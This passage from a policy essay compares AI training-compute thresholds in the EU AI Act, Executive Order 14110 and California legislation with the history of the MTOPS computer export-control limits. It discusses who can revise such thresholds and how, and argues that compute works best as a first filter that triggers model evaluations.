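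### Whether the count still ranks models

CTP overrated ordinary processors partly because it raised their scores for arithmetic on short numbers. A count of training operations doesn't have this fault, because switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers lets the chips work faster but doesn't change the number of operations for a given model and dataset.

Training compute is also a flawed way to rank AI models. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as a general predictor of ability but an imprecise indicator of danger. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised system for predicting protein shapes, changed parts of biochemistry after only a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's AI processors. By 2024, small language models had also begun to match much larger ones on some tests.

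The link between compute and ability is much firmer among general-purpose models trained at about the same time, and this is the main reason for using the measure. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). No comparable evidence ever supported CTP. But scaling laws predict a model's average error, and particular abilities can appear abruptly as compute increases, so the laws are of little help in judging whether a given dangerous ability will emerge just above a threshold or well below it.

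### Who can change the number

Congress fixed the MTOPS unit in the 1998 defence act. Lawmakers writing training thresholds have mostly tried to avoid fixing the number, but they have given regulators very different powers to change it:

| Rule | Who can change the number | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 defence act (MTOPS) | the president | report to Congress, then a wait of six months, later 60 days |
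| AI Act | European Commission | delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | updates "as needed on a regular basis" |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | a new state agency | updates to match technical developments and standards |
| California's law in force since 2026 | the legislature | yearly recommendations from a state department, due from January 2027 |

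The EU's procedure for updating its threshold is probably the strongest of those in force. The AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, in either direction, and to add other benchmarks and indicators. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a new vote on the whole. Parliament or the Council of member governments can block a change by objecting within three months, which either can extend to six. Congress had to pass a law to stop an MTOPS increase, so European lawmakers have an easier veto. The power to add indicators is also useful because the Commission could add a second measure if training compute stopped ranking models properly.

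The Commission can update the EU AI Act's compute threshold, but the act contains no formula or timetable for doing so, as Ansari points out. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. As of April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Some of the delay may be deliberate, because developers planning a model need to know the rules in advance, and frequent changes to the threshold make that harder.

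California legislators chose a weaker arrangement for updating the threshold than the one they had passed in SB 1047. A state department studies the definition each year and makes recommendations, but the number stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature votes to change it. The MTOPS threshold was in a similar position after 1998, except that the president could raise it himself. The House's refusal to repeal the MTOPS provisions in 2003 suggests that California could wait a long time for a vote.

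A federal agency regulating American AI developers might also be unable to claim the military and foreign affairs exemption that let the Bureau of Export Administration change the MTOPS limits without public consultation. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could authorise the agency to issue a rule at once and take comments afterwards. They add that Congress would have to state this power clearly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

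### Revisions without a risk assessment

Presidents raised the MTOPS limits on the basis of industry forecasts, without the assessment of military risk that Congress had required. The AI Act could lead the European Commission to revise its threshold in a similar way, because the Act's only test for a new number is whether it reflects the state of the art, such as advances in algorithms and hardware efficiency. A Commission official could meet that test by looking at the size of the latest models, without asking which of them were dangerous.

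An internal Commission planning note for 2026, known only through press reports, included the threshold review but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission follows that order, it will choose a new threshold before deciding what it should measure. The Commission may have changed its priorities since the note was written.

SB 1047 would have required the agency to ensure its thresholds applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. Pistillo and colleagues would accept raising or dropping a threshold if evidence showed that models at that level were safe, or if people had developed adequate protection against them. This is close to the test Goodman and colleagues proposed for their list of military tasks.

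Regulators of AI models should find such evidence easier to get than Commerce did. Visits to exported computers could not show what they were used for, whereas companies above a training threshold have to test their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. If models just above the threshold repeatedly proved harmless, regulators would have a reason to raise the threshold that didn't come from an industry forecast.

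Regulators would learn much less from these reports about models below the threshold, where improved algorithms are most likely to cause trouble, so they would have to test some of those models too. Pistillo and colleagues mention a proposal to monitor the use of computing power below the threshold, though its purpose is to catch companies splitting up their training runs.

Scheduled reviews help only if somebody does the analysis. In a survey of American federal agencies that Pistillo and colleagues cite, every agency said periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, though the agencies were judging their own work. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when these were due at fixed intervals. Winter and Bullock note that existing reviews often become box-ticking exercises, and the MTOPS reviews of 1999 to 2001 fit that description.

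### The MTOPS precedent in the debate

Few writers on training thresholds have used the history of MTOPS in any detail. Winter and Bullock are the main exception. They call the MTOPS controls a "cautionary tale" about how quickly technical progress can make a compute-based measure obsolete. They still consider a threshold almost certainly necessary for a scheme like Executive Order 14110. They recommend stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and updating it quickly.

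Winter and Bullock's account of the history is sound in outline, but they blame the unit for more than it caused. They describe nearly seven years in which MTOPS no longer had any significant relation to the purpose of the controls. CTP ranked machines badly, and officials fixed much of that with APP in 2006. Clusters, which Winter and Bullock also discuss, were a separate problem that APP did not solve. A government could therefore choose an excellent unit for AI and still fail by applying it to the wrong thing. Commerce applied its unit to single computers, and applying one to a whole training run avoids that particular mistake.

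Purpose clauses might not have helped much in the 1990s either. The 1998 act required the president to answer specific questions, but they still went unanswered.

Pistillo and colleagues, citing Winter and Bullock, warn that slow updates have made other definitions useless or counterproductive. Winter is an author of both works, so they are not independent. Lewis uses MTOPS to argue against controls on chips, but his main point, that buyers combined uncontrolled parts, doesn't apply to a threshold that counts all the compute used in a training run.

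In its discussion of export controls, *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments keep regulating AI by computing power because this suits their existing machinery for writing thresholds, licensing shipments and auditing infrastructure. The history of MTOPS gives this some support, since officials kept using the measure for years although they considered it invalid. But the argument applies better to chips than to training runs, because a training threshold involves no shipment to license and regulators have had to create new offices to administer it.

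### A cheap first filter

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, support using computing power as a tool of AI policy but report concern about making training thresholds the sole basis for it. They note that governments will need to change the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Pistillo and colleagues agree on both points and defend thresholds only in a limited role, as a filter that picks out models for closer examination. The results of that examination should determine what happens next.

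Training compute works well as a threshold because developers estimate it when they plan a training run, so they know before they start whether they will need tests or better security. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more direct, but nobody can do it until the model exists. The designers of CTP wanted a simple number for similar reasons, but theirs determined whether a company needed permission for a sale, so each error had serious consequences.

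More errors are acceptable in a compute threshold used as a filter, provided that the evaluations it triggers work and don't cost much. If the evaluations were superficial, the threshold would only determine which models had paperwork. If they were very expensive, companies would design models to stay under the threshold, as Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits on chips.

Lawmakers can also combine compute with a second criterion that changes differently over time. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. As chips got cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside the law without a revision. After that, the number of operations needed to reach $100 million would have kept rising as prices fell. A cost criterion helps avoid covering ordinary developers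 as computing gets cheaper, without the industry forecasts that officials used for MTOPS. But it makes the other problem worse, because a company using better algorithms could build an equally capable model for less money and fall outside the law sooner. California's present law instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. This protects small companies however much computing power they use, and leaves the 10²⁶ threshold unchanged.
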